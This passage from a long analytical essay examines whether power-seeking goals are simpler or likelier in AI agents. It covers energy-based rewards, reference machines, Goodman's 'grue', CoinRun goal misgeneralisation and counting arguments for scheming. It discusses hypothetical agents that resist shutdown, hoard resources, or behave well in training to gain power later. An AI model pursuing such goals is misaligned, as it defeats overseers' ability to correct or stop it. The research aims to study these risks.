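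Turner later accepted much of Ofer's point. Turner wrote that if an environment is time-reversible and the agent observes its full state, the situation is essentially the same as having goals over action histories, because each history leads to a unique state. Turner added that reversibility doesn't remove instrumental convergence if the agent can't observe everything. A camera that records only a few pixels may produce the same images after many different histories, so goals over those images can still favour keeping control.

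A physical record also doesn't make POWER equal in every environment. Ofer agreed that the argument fails if an agent can lose its ability to influence the world, since such an environment never has a regular tree of states. A robot that has really shut down makes no more choices, so its log stops. This is the case in the second row of the gridworld table, where the orbit count strongly favours staying on. A boxed robot can still leave different traces, so its log continues.

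A log hidden in the motion of molecules has the same effect as a text file with the same contents if all reward functions have equal weight, but the two can differ enormously under a simplicity prior. Ofer acknowledged that a goal can more easily reward a chosen series of actions when that series is easier to compute from the state. To refer to the text file, a goal might need only the file's name. The obvious way to recover the hidden log is to run the laws of physics backwards from an exact description of the room, then identify the button presses in the result. If the shortest program for doing this takes 1,000 bits, and a goal has to include it to refer to the log, then goals that refer to the log have at most about 10^−301 of the prior.

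## Rewards written in physical quantities

Physicists use energy and temperature for every system, not just for one task, so these quantities look less arbitrary than the gridworld encodings chosen by programmers or the unread blog chosen by Ofer. A very capable agent might also need goals written in such terms. Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that, of the goals we can program today, only those written purely in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined as an agent learns more. For example, if an agent's goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven, and it discovers that there are no souls, its goal no longer refers to anything.

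### Three short goals about stored energy

In a simplified model, the state is a single number E, the energy an agent has stored. E can't fall below 0 and has no upper limit. The model omits the record of past actions that reversible physics may keep.

| Goal | Reward at each step | What a capable agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise E | E | Collects energy for as long as there is any to collect |
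| Minimise E | −E | Empties its store and makes sure it stays empty |
| Keep E at c | minus the distance from E to c | Fills its store to c, then only replaces losses |

"Maximise E", where E is the agent's stored energy, is a standard example of a goal that favours power-seeking, since energy helps the agent get more energy and shutdown stops it from collecting any. "Minimise E" differs only by a minus sign, but it favours shutdown unless someone might refill the store afterwards, since a running agent has to hold a little energy.

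"Keep E at c" needs extra bits only for c. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* gives an upper bound of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits for a whole number n, or 17 bits for a thousand. Each target therefore has a small weight, but if the code for c leaves no strings unused, and "maximise", "minimise" and "keep at" are equally long, then all the targets together weigh as much as "maximise E" or "minimise E" alone. Some targets also favour power-seeking. For example, 10^100 is short to write, and an agent that must bring E as close to it as possible will act like a maximiser until E reaches it.

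Other physical quantities raise the same difficulty. Tegmark's candidates include the universe's computational capacity and "causal entropy", a stand-in for future opportunities. Maximising causal entropy is almost the same as keeping options open, and putting a minus sign in front of the reward reverses the goal. Tegmark finds it hard to see why any one of these quantities would be special.

### The same energy on a bounded scale

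The state encoding could record B = E/(1 + E) instead of E. B rises from 0 towards 1 as E grows, and the change is reversible, since E = B/(1 − B). In the new encoding, "maximise B" is the short goal, and the old goal becomes the longer "maximise B/(1 − B)".

The two goals rank sure outcomes identically, because more E always means more B, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose an agent can have E = 5 for certain, or a 10% chance of E = 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has a higher expected E (10 against 5) but a lower expected B (0.10 against 0.83). An agent maximising expected B would take the gamble only if the chance of success exceeded 84%. If the chance were below 5/6, it would refuse the gamble however large the prize.

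The next table gives the highest risk of losing everything that each agent would accept for a chance to double its store.

| Present E | Present B | Risk accepted when maximising E | Risk accepted when maximising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.833 | 50% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 50% | 0.005% |

Both agents take any risk-free gain, so a B-maximiser still favours getting more energy when nobody can stop it. But if getting more means a fight it could lose, it becomes less willing to fight as its store grows.

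The goals can also rank plans differently when nothing is uncertain, because rewards add up over time. Under E, holding 100 units for one step and nothing for the next nine gives a total of 100, while holding 5 units for all ten steps gives 50. Under B, the totals are 0.99 and 8.33.

If the conversion formula takes ten bits in either direction, "maximise E" has 1,024 times the weight of "maximise B" in one encoding and 1/1,024 of its weight in the other. Changing the encoding reverses the odds, as swapping the codes of Workshop and Off did.

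A physicist might answer that E is the proper variable because it adds. Two stores of 5 units hold 10, whereas two stores with B = 0.83 have a joint B of 0.91. Philosophers of measurement have disputed whether a quantity has only one proper way of adding. Ellis suggested that we could combine lengths by joining rods at right angles instead of end to end, so that lengths of 3 and 4 combine to make 5. *Alternative combining operations in extensive measurement* (1998) argues that a good theory of measurement should not treat this as an alternative way of combining lengths.

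Even if additivity singles out E, physicists don't always work with the additive variable. Speeds can't exceed the speed of light, and they don't add. Rapidity, a function of speed, has no upper limit and does add for motion along a line. Suppose an agent can choose between a sure rapidity of 1, which is 76% of the speed of light, and a gamble with a 20% chance of rapidity 10 and an 80% chance of standing still. The gamble doubles the average rapidity but cuts the average speed from 76% to 20% of the speed of light. Physicists use both variables, and the choice between them determines whether maximising average speed or maximising average rapidity is the shorter goal to write.

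The additivity of energy also doesn't determine how much an agent values its second five units compared with its first. The idea of power doesn't help us choose a scale either. Tarsney warns that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The gamble on E = 100 is an example, because whether it offers more power than a sure 5 depends on how we weigh a small chance of a lot of energy against a certainty of a little.

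### Goodman's riddle

B rises whenever E does, but other variables need not. Let G equal E before some date T and −E afterwards. An agent that maximises G has reason to hold energy until T and to get rid of it afterwards. If the agent maximises long-run average reward, the period before T makes no difference, so emptying its store and shutting down immediately is optimal. In a language that has G as a basic word, "maximise G" is as short as "maximise E" is in ours.

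G is an energy version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Given some future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" implies that it will be blue.

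Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention t to define "green". The two vocabularies have the same form, so no rule about form can favour ours. The same argument applies to energy, since E equals G before T and −G afterwards.

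Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, states the riddle in terms of simplicity. Occam's razor seems to favour "all emeralds are green", but adding the word "grue" to the language makes "all emeralds are grue" simpler. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) applies this to reference machines, arguing that the simplicity prior gives us no reason to expect another 0 after a run of 0s unless we have a principled reason to prefer a "natural" machine to a "gruesome" one.

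We can settle the riddle about colours by looking at the first emerald dug up after t, but no observation can refute "maximise G", because a goal makes no predictions. Watching the agent may also fail to reveal its goal in time. If T is far off, a G-maximiser that discounts the future steeply will collect energy for years, just as an E-maximiser would.

### Are B and G unnatural?

Most people will feel that green and E are natural and that grue and G are contrived. The philosopher David Lewis turned this feeling into a theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*. In his theory, some properties are perfectly natural, and physics has a central role in identifying them. One property is more natural than another if its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones is shorter and less complex. Naturalness therefore depends on description length again,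 in a language that the world is supposed to fix. If E were basic in that language, the definition of G would need a date and the definition of B would need a fraction, so "maximise E" would be shorter than either rival.

This approach has several difficulties. Ted Sider pointed out that greenness and grueness may both have only infinite definitions in fundamental terms, in which case they tie. We also don't have the final physics that would tell us which properties are basic. For mass alone, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight kinds of candidate, including exact masses, ratios of mass, and comparisons such as "greater in mass than". For energy, E would fit the basic facts better than B if those facts were ratios, but the two would fit equally well if the facts were only comparisons between stores, because E and B put all stores in the same order.

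Shamik Dasgupta raises a deeper objection, directed at the claim that truths about natural properties are more valuable to know. Dasgupta invents "graturalness", which grueness has to a higher degree than greenness, and asks why anyone should care about naturalness rather than graturalness. For any merit a defender finds in naturalness, Dasgupta constructs a parallel merit for graturalness.

Someone forecasting what agents will want can avoid this objection, because they only need to know which variables designers and agents use. Goodman's own solution to the riddle also appealed to usage. He argued that we project "green" and not "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in far more past predictions. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that natural properties are also easier to refer to, so intelligent beings elsewhere would be much more likely to have a word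 for triangles than for some gerrymandered class of figures. Either consideration is a good reason to ignore G when predicting what designers will write.

Entrenchment gives E less support. Phones show their charge as a percentage, and an agent that maximises that number has nothing more to gain at 100%. Naturalness doesn't help to choose between "maximise E" and "minimise E" either. Some philosophers hold that the negation of a property is exactly as natural as the property, and it is hard to see why a minus sign would make a quantity less natural. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) mentions a proposal to use the laws of physics as the reference machine, which is part of the search for a natural machine, but a minus sign would presumably add little description length there too.

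### Dividing a universe into regions

Some results about resources need no prior over goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe as a set of regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one independently. Resources determine which actions are available. The agent's utility is a sum of one term per region and depends only on the final state.

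An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever happens there. Suppose the agent can extract resources from such a region with no lasting loss and use them to get a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy takes some resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, this still holds whenever the improvement elsewhere exceeds the most the region's term can vary.

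Their example is a universe of bits in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a bit, which destroys the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. If the agent is indifferent to one region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it does value the region, it still burns the bits there or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0.

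The theorem applies only to goals that extra resources can help achieve. The goal "leave every bit as it was" is also a sum over regions, but an agent with that goal halts at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they don't count or weight goals in their proofs, so the claim about "most" agents still needs a prior over goals.

They also concede that real physics has "no intrinsic boundaries between regions". If redrawing the boundaries leaves the utility of every state of the universe unchanged, the agent behaves as before, although it may no longer count as indifferent to any region. But a goal is often short because it applies one rule to every region, and the same rule with new boundaries can be a different goal. Suppose two regions hold 5 units of energy each, and the agent can use up the energy in one to open a fuel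 deposit that raises the other to 100.

| Rule | Leave both alone | Drain one region | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up E over the two regions | 10 | 100 | Drain |
| Add up B over the two regions | 1.67 | 0.99 | Leave alone |
| Merge the regions, then work out B | 0.91 | 0.99 | Drain |

Measured by E, the drained region is worth at most 5 to the agent and the other region gains 95, so the theorem guarantees that the agent takes the energy. Measured by B, the drained region is worth 0.83 and the other region gains only 0.16, so the theorem doesn't apply. Merging the two regions reverses the agent's choice, even though the rule is still "maximise B".

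The agent must act independently in each region, which limits the possible divisions. For example, a boundary can't run through the middle of a machine if work on one half affects the other. Two whole regions can still be merged.

### Translating between atoms and everyday objects

People usually care about batteries, switches and rooms, which don't appear in a list of particles. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum description in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may be undefined until somebody translates it.

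de Blanc's method is to construct a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each new state, φ gives a probability for each old state, and the new state's utility is the corresponding average of the old utilities. A search chooses φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model predicts the other's transitions and sensor readings as accurately as possible. Only the structure of the models counts. The names of the states make no difference, so this method is immune to the relabelling that causes trouble for description lengths.

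de Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends with the ends, and the second and fourth of the five cells with the two inner cells of the old corridor. It split the middle cell almost equally between those two. The agent's original goal, to stand at the right end, therefore came through unchanged.

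Goals about the inside of the corridor translate less accurately. Under the same map, "stand in the second cell" becomes a goal that gives full reward in the second cell and about half in the middle one. No goal from the old model can make the middle cell the single best place to stand, because its value is always an average of its neighbours' values. The agent's sensors can tell the ends apart, so if the agent begins at an end, translating its state into the old model and back almost certainly returns it to the same cell. If it begins in the middle, this happens only 28% of the time.

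Translating between atoms and household objects presents the same problem on a vast scale. A huge number of atomic arrangements count as a working off switch, and a half-melted switch would get some average value. Tegmark adds that most possible arrangements of the universe's particles contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences give little guidance on valuing them. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

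Translating a goal also makes its program longer, because the program has to include φ. This extra length cancels when we compare goals about household objects with each other, as the length of the code for reading the inventory did in Montezuma's Revenge. It doesn't cancel when we compare them with "maximise E" or "minimise E", which don't need φ. If the shortest way to pick out an off switch among atoms takes 10,000 bits, goals about the switch have almost no weight in the language of physics, like goals about a log hidden in the motion of molecules. In a language with a word for the switch, "keep it on" and "keep it off" are equally short.

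*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts, in the sense that the hidden variables in one agent's model are a function of those in the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. This would be a good reason to expect different agents to share some version of energy. But B and E are functions of each other, so two agents could satisfy such a guarantee and still disagree about whether to gamble a sure 5 units on a 10% chance of 100.

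## Rewards written in the features a network has learned

Two agents that share a concept of energy can still measure it on different scales, so a shared physics doesn't determine which goals are short. With a trained neural network, however, nobody has to choose a language for describing goals, because training has already produced one. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, and its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers in them. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an algorithm that changes the weights a little at a time to improve the network's score. As the weights change, the network comes to compute intermediate quantities, called features, that help with its task. An image classifier might have a feature for fur, and a language model might have one for politeness. If the network also comes to pursue a goal, the goal can be written in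 terms of features the network already computes.

On this proposal, the architecture, training data and training algorithm determine which goals are simple to represent. Nobody picks the features by hand, unlike in the Montezuma's Revenge example, and which features a network has is a matter of fact, as Turner said of state encodings. That would remove much of the arbitrariness in "short to describe", although which goals are short to describe could still differ between networks.

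### Two measures of simplicity

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses in which people call a network's algorithm simple. Rewriting simplicity depends on how long the algorithm would be if someone rewrote it in a language such as Python, and parameter simplicity depends on roughly how many parameters the network uses to implement it.

Rewriting length is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language in the same way. Carlsmith is not sure that the constant this introduces can be ignored in arguments about goals. Rewriting length also depends on how abstractly the algorithm must be described, since without some required level of abstraction, a Python program that copies out every weight would count as a rewriting.

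SGD works with a limited number of parameters, not with a Python version of the network. An algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves more for other computations that improve the score. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to expect training to favour simplicity, but it applies directly only to parameter simplicity. Training would favour short programs only to the extent that they also need few parameters.

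Another common reason is that patterns in the real world tend to be simple, so a learner with a bias towards simple functions predicts well. Carlsmith points out that this reason is much weaker for goals because, unless some form of moral realism holds, there are no true goals for a simplicity bias to help find. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the explanation has a gap even for predictions. In classical learning theory, there are proofs that a learner choosing from a sufficiently limited class of functions will probably have similar error on new data and training data. Recent accounts of large networks rely instead on the simplicity of the individual function, such as its small weights or short description. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects those properties to accuracy on new data, and calling them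 "simplicity" makes the missing step easy to overlook.

Parameter use and program length do converge in one idealised case. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers, the architecture behind most language models, that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight to a fixed precision δ. Measure the size of a network by adding up the pth powers of its weights, ignoring signs. For a function f with a long shortest program, the smallest network that computes f has size close to

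δ^p × K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The logarithm appears because most of the information is in which weights are non-zero, and specifying each one's position takes a logarithmic number of bits. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, so the result suggests an indirect pressure towards short programs.

But we can't use the formula to choose a reference machine. It holds for all of them, because changing the machine adds only a constant, which is negligible in the limit. We also can't use the formula to settle close comparisons between goals. If K(f) is a million bits, the formula gives a size of about 50,000 in units of δ^p. Another 100 bits adds only about 5 to that size, while a 1% error in the formula would be 500.

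Musat's theorem also concerns the smallest possible network, which SGD may not find. A partial negative result shows that, as these looped networks grow, drawing each weight independently at random produces either hardly any networks with small total weight or almost only networks that never output anything.

### What untrained networks compute

Ordinary networks without a loop behave more like the simplicity prior. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Each function takes seven bits and returns one, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They estimated each function's K by applying Lempel–Ziv compression to its list of 128 outputs.

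When the weights came from a narrow distribution, the probability of a function with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^−K. The number of such functions grows as 2^K, so every level of complexity was about equally likely. When the distribution was eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were more likely as a group because there are so many of them.

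Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and choosing among them at random was no better than guessing. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern. The work mostly concerns the bias networks have before training, and Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from further biases that training adds.

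These experiments make an exponential simplicity weighting more plausible as a description of real networks, but they concern whole input–output functions rather than goals. The measured K also depends on how the function is encoded. If the inputs are in numerical order, a function that returns the last input bit produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which compresses well. If the inputs are in random order, the same function's outputs look like noise. Mingard and colleagues say that other complexity measures give similar results, so this compression method isn't essential.

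The architecture also matters. An activation function is the nonlinear step that follows the weighted sums in each layer, and the popular ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that nearly all ReLU networks with random weights compute smooth, compressible functions, regardless of the network's depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rises sharply as depth and weights increase. Adding each layer's input to its output lowers complexity, and multiplying features together raises it. Replacing the activation function in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, had a similar effect on how repetitive its random output was.

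Teney and colleagues compare choosing an architecture to choosing coordinates. Points drawn uniformly in Cartesian coordinates are distributed differently from points drawn uniformly in polar coordinates, and the architecture likewise determines which functions random weights usually produce.

A further experiment trained networks on handwritten digits next to a coloured band. A network could predict the label well from either the digit or the intensity of the colour. The experiment varied a constant that multiplied the input to each activation, which changed how complex the network's functions were before training. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, a small constant led the network to rely on colour. A medium one made it better at using the digit, and a large one made it worse again. The training data didn't change, so which feature was easier to learn depended on the architecture.

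The required form of the answer also matters. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to design new activation functions for more than 20 datasets. With the same digit images and correct answers, the new activation functions were hardly better than ReLU when a network had to sort the images into ten classes, but clearly better when it had to give the digit's value as a single number. In the second case, the trained networks also computed more complex functions.

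Measuring the learned function rather than its weights would avoid some of this dependence. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) approximates a trained network by a polynomial and treats a lower degree as simpler. Two networks that compute the same function then get the same score, even if their weights differ. But the score still depends on the input variables. If a network receives stored energy E, the reward E is a polynomial of degree one. If it receives B = E/(1 + E) instead, the same reward is B/(1 − B), which isn't a polynomial.

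If a random network computes the robot's reward for each state, rewards that favour staying on are at least as probable as rewards that favour shutdown, whatever the state encoding. In the set-up of *Neural Redshift*, the network's output is a weighted sum of its last features plus a constant, and the weights and the constant are each as likely to be negative as positive. Reversing all their signs changes the reward function from R to −R, so the two are equally probable. As in the gridworld, if shutdown is strictly best under R, staying on is strictly best under −R. Each reward function that favours shutdown is therefore matched by an equally probable one that favours staying on.

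This is the inequality Turner couldn't prove for reference machines in general. It is weak, because even odds would satisfy it, and it applies only before training, because training that rewards one behaviour more than another breaks the symmetry.

### The coin at the end of the level

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, have a theory of how training data change which feature a network uses. They suppose that a learner chooses the model p with the smallest value of

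L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the length of the model's description, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the model predicts imperfectly. The learner selects a crude model with a short description when there are few examples, and a more accurate model with a longer description when there are enough examples to justify the added length.

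L depends on the learning algorithm, because an algorithm can have built-in prior knowledge. Marty and colleagues estimate L from how quickly the learner learns a feature, so a simple feature is one that takes few examples to learn. They tested the theory on images in which a digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark all helped predict the label. Across their experiments, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976.

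If two models fit the training data equally well, D is the same for both, so the learner's choice depends only on L, and more data of the same kind can't change it. The best-known example with goals comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021). In CoinRun, the platform game used in the experiment, an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, trained agents often missed it and went to the end of the level.

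This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are both short in English, and pursuing either one earned the same reward in training. The experiment suggests that going right was simpler for the network, although it didn't measure how simple either goal was.

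Suppose the goal of going right takes 1,000 fewer bits to specify than the goal of getting the coin, and the go-right model needs one extra bit for each training level with a moved coin.

| Share of training levels with a moved coin | Levels needed before "get the coin" is preferred |
|---|---|
| 0 | No number is enough |
| 1% | More than 100,000 |
| 10% | More than 10,000 |

The figures are invented, and Marty and colleagues tested their theory on labelled images rather than on agents. But the CoinRun results are consistent with the theory. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were more likely to pursue the coin if it was randomly placed in more of their training levels. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

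The original agents may not have ignored the coin completely. An agent that ignores a moved coin will still run into it fairly often, and Langosco and colleagues found that theirs missed it less often than such an agent would. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar but small difference. Its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for an agent that ignored it. The difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the agent tended to run straight past the coin.

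Later work has focused on preventing the problem. The same 2023 paper describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels, without any reward information from them, and learned to pursue the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a training method that aims to limit how far an agent can fall short of the best possible score on any level. Its checks also showed that the agents that failed were still competent, since they did well on levels where the two goals agreed and were good at pursuing the wrong goal on the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

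Going right isn't a way of seeking power, so these experiments don't show that power-seeking goals are simple to express in a network's learned features. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer, because it involves an object that is often useful. A language model agent moved around a gridworld, and when a locked door blocked its way, it always fetched the key and reached its goal. But keys also influenced its behaviour when they had no use. The suggested explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a model's training text can make pursuing an often useful object a simple goal to express in its learned features, even when the task gives no reason to pursue it.

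### Pointing at a concept the network already has

A program that defined goals such as "obey" and "stop when told" in terms of atoms or pixels would be very long. But a language model already learns much about orders, permission and stopping from human text. Marty and colleagues suggest that this kind of earlier training makes complex solutions easier to learn, because the network has already absorbed much of the necessary structure.

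Carlsmith roughly estimates how many parameters a concept like "honesty" could take up. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them for concepts of this complexity, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. A goal that avoided the concept would need at most that many fewer parameters. Even this overstates the difference, because a capable model will need to represent honesty and instructions whatever its goal is. Only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal count.

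This extra complexity can be thought of as a pointer that picks out one of the model's many concepts. If there are 2^50 concepts and the encoding is efficient, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit and concludes that pointing at an average concept, rather than the easiest one, takes at most 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

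Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training favours simplicity. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 out of a trillion is negligible. If goals follow a simplicity prior, 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15. Carlsmith doesn't assume that SGD chooses models in proportion to such a prior. Mingard and colleagues observed the same rate, a factor of two per bit, for the functions of small random networks. This is some evidence that such a prior could matter, but they didn't study pointers to concepts in a trained model.

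The pointers may also all be the same length. If every concept has a 50-bit address, the simplicity prior gives "obey", "stop when told" and "gain resources" the same probability, and the probability of any type of goal is its share of the concepts. Suppose a model has one concept for "obey", one for "stop when told" and 98 for different kinds of resource. Then 98% of the probability is on goals of gaining some resource. If the model has a single concept for all resources, the figure is one third. As with the Dreamland states, the result depends on how finely the model divides things up.

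Alternatively, some concepts could have shorter addresses than others. Carlsmith imagines a numbered database in which the intended goal is at position 12,634 and "get reward in this episode" is at position 35,364. Some goal that would motivate scheming, which here means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power, is among the first hundred. The table shows the odds under a simplicity prior, ignoring the few bits needed to mark where each address ends.

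| Target of the goal | Position | Bits in the address | Weight relative to position 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that motivates scheming | 100 | 6.6 | 1 |
| The intended goal | 12,634 | 13.6 | 1/126 |
| Reward in this episode | 35,364 | 15.1 | 1/354 |

Swapping the first two positions would make the intended goal 126 times as likely as the scheming goal, so it matters which concepts get the low numbers. If the order depended only on the complexity of the concept, training might produce a model whose goal is to maximise hydrogen, even if its tasks were all about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions and suggests that concepts that matter during training may be easier to turn into goals. That would make the intended goal more likely, because it is among the most important concepts in training. "Stop when told" might get an especially low number in a model whose training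 often interrupts it, as might "gain resources" in a model trained on strategy games.

Treating a goal as a single pointer may also be too simple. A model that pretends to share its designers' aims has to work out when to pretend, and Carlsmith notes that this reasoning could take extra parameters. Overall, Carlsmith thinks that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other models, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

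### The dispute over counting arguments

Much of the debate about scheming has been about the number of possible goals rather than their length. *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out the usual argument, which is that if there are many more Xs than Ys in some space, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For scheming, the Xs are long-term goals that would give a model a reason to behave well in training, and the Ys are the goals its designers want.

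Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that, by similar reasoning, neural networks shouldn't be able to generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. In the seven-bit experiment, for example, only one of the functions that fit the training half gets the rest entirely right. When the target was simple, trained networks still did far better than a function picked at random from those that fit the training half.

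Critics replied that overfitting, in which a network learns its training data but fails on new data, really was a problem until researchers found ways to avoid it, and that we might similarly expect scheming until someone learns to prevent it. Others accepted that a uniform distribution over goals is a poor model of training, but disagreed about how much evidence a less precise counting argument provides.

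The results from the seven-bit networks partly support both sides. They show that a count of functions can be a very poor guide to what a network learns, but the networks' success depended on how strongly they were biased towards simple functions. Rejecting the uniform count therefore does not establish which goals a given network's bias favours.

CoinRun limits the comparison with overfitting in another way. Its agents coped well with new levels as long as the coin was at the right-hand end, so they generalised in the ordinary sense. They still had the wrong goal, because training had never separated reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end. Good performance on new data of the same kind is therefore poor evidence of what an agent will do when the goals call for different actions. However, critics of counting arguments can point out that a modest variety of coin positions was enough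 to correct the agents, even though the number of possible wrong goals remained enormous.

Carlsmith, whose report was the main target of Belrose and Pope, also warns against confusing counting with simplicity. Training can easily land on some goal in a large set even if no goal in the set has a short description. In Carlsmith's example, "the murderer is a man" may have a prior probability of 50% only because half the people in town are men. Calling that hypothesis simple adds no information beyond the count. Counting scheming goals therefore can't establish what an argument from simplicity needs, which is that individual scheming goals are simple to specify in the features the network has learned.

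### Do different networks learn the same features?

If all capable networks ended up with the same features, a forecast wouldn't have to average over many possible encodings. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models become more alike as they improve because they are converging on a shared model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and kinds of data "overwhelming", but adds that there is no consensus on what the representations are converging to.

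To measure how similar two networks' features are, researchers commonly give both networks the same inputs and check how much each input's nearest neighbours overlap in the two feature spaces. For example, both networks might place a picture of a cat near the same other pictures. Other tests compare the whole pattern of distances between inputs. Some similarity arises by chance and can grow with the size of the networks, so researchers calibrate the scores to correct for it.

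*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposed a more limited version, the Aristotelian hypothesis, on which networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this was because, after calibration, the overlap between neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth in a measure of overall similarity disappeared. They show that the calibration itself can make that growth disappear, because it corrects the highest score found over many layers, and conclude that overall convergence remains an open question.

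*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026) found convergence in how inputs relate to one another, including relations that span the whole dataset. This convergence weakened at both small and large scales as the test required distances to match more closely. The evidence is therefore much stronger for shared relations than for a shared scale.

A test that compares nearest neighbours can miss differences that are important for goals. Suppose one network represents E and another represents the bounded B, for energy stores of every whole number of units from 1 to 100. For every store above 3 units, the two nearest neighbours are the same on both scales, so the networks would match almost perfectly on the test. But the step from 1 unit to 2 is the same size as the step from 99 to 100 on the first scale, and about 1,700 times as large on the second. If each network's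 goal were to maximise its feature, the first would gamble a large store for a larger one much more readily.

Most of this research also concerns images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states that the extension to models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored. Those models are closest to the states and transitions in arguments about power-seeking, because they have to represent what an agent can still do after each action.

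Networks might converge on similar features partly because their developers share habits. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU and similar components became popular because researchers collectively searched for architectures that suit real-world data. Someone predicting how AI systems will behave over the next few years could still use features that are common for this reason, but those features might not appear in systems with a very different design.

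Two networks with identical features could still differ in how simple a given goal is for each of them. Two copies of one language model start with the same concepts of obedience and resources. If a developer then trains one copy to follow instructions and the other to win a trading game, different concepts may become easy to turn into goals in each copy, even though the features they use to describe the world could still be nearly the same.

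## Choosing a natural machine, or doing without one

Training gives each network its own language for describing goals, and even two copies of one network can come to differ in which goals have short descriptions. Some researchers have looked for a general argument for choosing one reference machine, or have averaged over all of them. Other results hold on every machine and so don't require choosing one.

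### Machines that simulate one another

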